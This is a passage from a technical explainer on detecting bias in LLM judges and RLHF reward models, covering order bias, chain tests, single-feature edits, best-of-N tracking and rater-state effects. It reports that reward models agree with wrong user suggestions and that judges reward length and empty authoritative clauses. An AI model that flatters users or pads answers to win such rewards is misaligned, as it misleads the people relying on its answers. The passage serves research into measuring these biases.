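A small, constant b does not rule out other biases either. For the five judges in the Moon experiment that most favored the empty clauses, the fit found 61 percent of the best answers on average. Taking a majority vote over both orders, a common remedy for order bias, left that figure at 61 percent.

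If relabeling is impossible, Cai and colleagues' loop condition shows whether the existing comparisons can determine b, provided that the dataset records the order.

### Adding log-odds along a chain

Another test is whether log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons, as the Bradley–Terry model requires. In the earlier three-response example with b = 1, the sum differs from the log-odds of the direct comparison by 0.07.

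Detecting a difference this small takes many labels. The variance of log-odds estimated from n labels is about 1/(n × p × (1 − p)), where p is the share of labels that favor one response. The shares in the example are 69, 69 and 84 percent, so the variance of the misfit is about 16.9/n. With about 15,000 comparisons per pair, the misfit equals two standard errors, and a test would still miss it half the time. Detecting it four times out of five takes about 29,000 comparisons per pair.

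A stronger order bias is easier to detect. With b = 2, the misfit is 0.15, which equals two standard errors at about 2,400 comparisons per pair. Xing's example, in which the fit ranks the wrong response first, has a misfit of about 2.0 and reaches that threshold at about 20. The chain test can find severe violations with few comparisons, but it will rarely detect order noise.

Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, prove that when judges compare every pair among n responses k times, the smallest misfit to the model that a test can reliably detect shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nk). With ten times as many responses, a test can therefore detect the same misfit with one-tenth as many comparisons per pair, although the total still rises because there are about a hundred times as many pairs. Preference datasets rarely compare the same response more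 than once, so a developer would usually have to collect new labels for this test.

A failed chain test shows that something other than a difference in scores affects the labels, but it doesn't identify the cause or show whether it matters. For example, Makur and Singh cite home advantage in sports as a standard reason for the model to fail, but if every team plays each opponent equally often at home and away, the stronger team still wins more often. The test cannot detect a length bonus, because that bonus adds up along chains just as quality does.

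### Editing one feature at a time

A developer can measure a preference for a feature directly by creating two versions of a response that differ only in that feature and showing them to the judges in both orders. If the versions are equally good, the log-odds of preferring the version with the feature, averaged over the two orders, measure the bonus that the judges give the feature.

It is hard to change only one feature of an answer at a time. When Xu and colleagues added authoritative-sounding clauses to answers, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer version every time. But judges penalized answers padded with obvious filler. An experiment that treated both edits as added length could have shown a bonus for length, a penalty or no effect, depending on the proportion of each edit.

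*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) applies this approach to 12 kinds of bias, including length, assertiveness and sycophancy. Most of the judges it tested were susceptible to many of these biases. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong reward model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an older model, were both highly susceptible to several.

Whether a response agrees with the user depends on the prompt, so one can vary this feature by editing the prompt without changing the responses. Fein and colleagues selected questions on which a reward model gave the correct answer its highest score, then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the five reward models agreed with it 24 to 63 percent of the time.

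They also tested correct suggestions, an important control. Skywork-Qwen-8B agreed with 96 percent of correct suggestions and 24 percent of wrong ones. The older DeBERTa model agreed with 60 percent of correct suggestions and 63 percent of wrong ones. It had answered all of these questions correctly without a suggestion, so even a correct suggestion made it much less accurate. Its 63 percent agreement with wrong suggestions therefore cannot be explained simply by a tendency to agree.

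Testing the judges and the reward model on the same edited responses helps show where the reward model's preference for a feature comes from. If both favor the feature, the reward model probably learned the preference from the labels. If only the reward model favors it, the feature may have been correlated with quality in the training data, as agreeing with the user is when most users' claims are true. But the test covers only the features that the developer thought to edit.

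### Tracking a feature in best-of-N

The remaining test measures how optimizing for the learned reward changes how often the feature appears. The developer draws, for example, 64 responses to each of several hundred prompts and scores them all. For each N from 1 to 64, they plot how often the highest-scoring of N responses has the feature. They can use the same 64 responses for every N by averaging over all subsets of that size. The plot should show the feature's frequency rather than the reward, because Wu found that the reward rises with N even for a model trained on coin-toss labels.

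Flattening does not change this curve. If a feature is unrelated to quality and the reward model has learned from enough labels with noise but no bias, the curve should be flat. With the bonus of 0.6 from the earlier agreement example, the share of agreeing responses rises from 30 percent to 37 percent at N = 2 and 54 percent at N = 16. With one selection for each of 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a test could easily miss the increase at N = 2 but not the one at N = 16.

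A single curve for all prompts can be misleading. In the best-of-N experiment by Shapira and colleagues, agreement rose on some prompts and fell on others, so averaging them together could have produced a nearly flat line.

A rising curve does not prove bias, since a feature that accompanies good answers will also become more common. A biased reward can also produce a falling curve if real quality differences outweigh the bonus. For questions with known answers, the developer can compare the curve with how common the feature is among correct responses. Best-of-64 is also fairly mild optimization, moving the policy by a KL divergence of at most 3.2, so it may miss behavior that appears only when reinforcement learning moves the policy further.

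### What preference labels cannot separate

As Xing's proof implies, none of these tests can tell from preference labels alone whether a feature has real value or judges merely like it. Xu and colleagues prove the same for a judge that also has an order bias. Its log-odds of preferring A, when A comes first, are

quality(A) − quality(B) + c × (x(A) − x(B)) + b

Here x is the amount of the feature in a response and c is the judge's bonus per unit. Adding δ × x to the quality of every response and subtracting δ from c leaves every preference probability unchanged. The labels therefore determine the sum of quality and c × x, but not how much of it comes from each term. They can determine b, because the same response can appear in either slot.

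More data does not help determine c. Xu and colleagues varied c by up to 1 in either direction in 48 sets of real comparisons, refitting the qualities each time. The fit never got worse, to four decimal places, even in sets with 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

Statistical software will still report a value for c if the developer gives it a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. With the usual priors, the estimate is approximately

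c ≈ covariance(fitted score, x) / variance(x)

This treats any variation in the fitted score that is associated with the feature as bias, which is correct only if true quality is unrelated to the feature. Methods that remove any correlation between reward and length rely on the same assumption.

The Moon answers were designed to meet this assumption, and the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of best answers found for the five judges that most favored the empty clauses. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher, and the correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52 to 43 percent. The correction also slightly worsened results on Nectar, a dataset of answers ranked by GPT-4. That result is harder to interpret because GPT-4's rankings favor detail, and the correction may only have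 moved the ranking away from that preference.

In simulations, the correction did harm when the correlation between quality and the feature exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the settings. The threshold was higher when the judge's bias was stronger. A developer cannot calculate this correlation directly from a dataset, because true quality cannot be determined from the labels.

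Outside evidence can make c measurable. Xu and colleagues presented the same content in two versions, one terse and one with the empty clauses, and required the fit to give both the same quality. With 40 pieces of content, moving c away from its best value lowered the log-likelihood by up to 172.7, compared with zero when each version had its own quality. But the requirement is itself a judgment about quality, which the researchers could make because they had written the clauses to add nothing. With ordinary responses, they would still have to find out whether the longer version is better.

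Labels from a more trustworthy source are another option. LLMBar is a benchmark of response pairs for which people have determined the better answer. In one subset, designed to mislead judges, the longer answer was better in only 13 percent of pairs, but GPT-4o-mini preferred it in 40 percent. A correction fitted to the human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with them from 58 to 86 percent. On the benchmark's natural pairs, where GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer about as often as people did, the correction barely changed agreement.

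Xu and colleagues also used a small set of trusted labels to decide when to apply a correction that did not itself learn from those labels. They applied it only if the corrected scores agreed with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected scores did. With 10 or more trusted labels, this rule led them to apply the correction in none of the 60 sets of answers where the feature reflected real quality, though the true rate could still be as high as 6 percent. Even with 40 labels, the rule led them to apply the correction only 59 percent of the time when it was appropriate.

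Trusted labels help only if their source does not share the bias. If a stronger AI judge also favors confident elaboration, its labels will make that elaboration seem valuable. Checking facts, running code, or giving people the time and means to verify an answer provides more independent evidence.

### Rater state as a test of the criterion

The distinction between noise and bias can also be applied to a recently proposed effect that is not in the table. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that labels may depend on the raters' state. They hypothesize that raters under sustained distress may come to prefer responses that validate the user's feelings immediately and postpone practical advice.

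If raters' states vary independently and their effects toward and away from validation average to zero, those effects act as noise. The same arithmetic applies to a pool of judges with different order biases. A persistent shift in one direction does not average out. If 20 percent of labels come from distressed raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response, two otherwise equal responses split 53 to 47 instead of evenly, a reward shift of 0.12. At β = 0.1, this makes the validating response 3.3 times as likely as the other.

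The direction of a context effect matters, as well as how many raters share it. If all raters are tired and only pay less attention, more of their labels become random, which flattens the learned reward. Shared fatigue biases the reward only if it also changes which kind of response raters favor, or if tired raters see different comparisons from rested ones.

Effects that average to zero across the whole workforce can still distort a dataset's results if raters who work together share them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. These raters provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. If each gives one label on an evenly matched comparison, the correlation raises the standard error of the result from 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points, which is more than the 3-point shift in the example above. In a single dataset,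 such an effect could look like a lasting preference, and only labels from other groups could distinguish the two.

This is still a hypothesis with an audit plan, and nobody has measured the effect yet. The evidence that annotation work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about people who rank chatbot responses. They predict that the preference for validation grows with exposure to disturbing material, but testing this requires records of individual raters that companies do not publish.

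The proposed pilot study instead examines outputs from three successive training stages of Tulu 3 8B, an open language model. It would measure features such as how early a response validates the user, on 200 prompts that range from grief to neutral questions. Even a clear pattern would not show that raters' states caused it, especially since GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for one of those stages. A direct test would randomly assign the same comparisons to raters at the start and end of their shifts, and check whether the later labels are merely less consistent or favor validation more.
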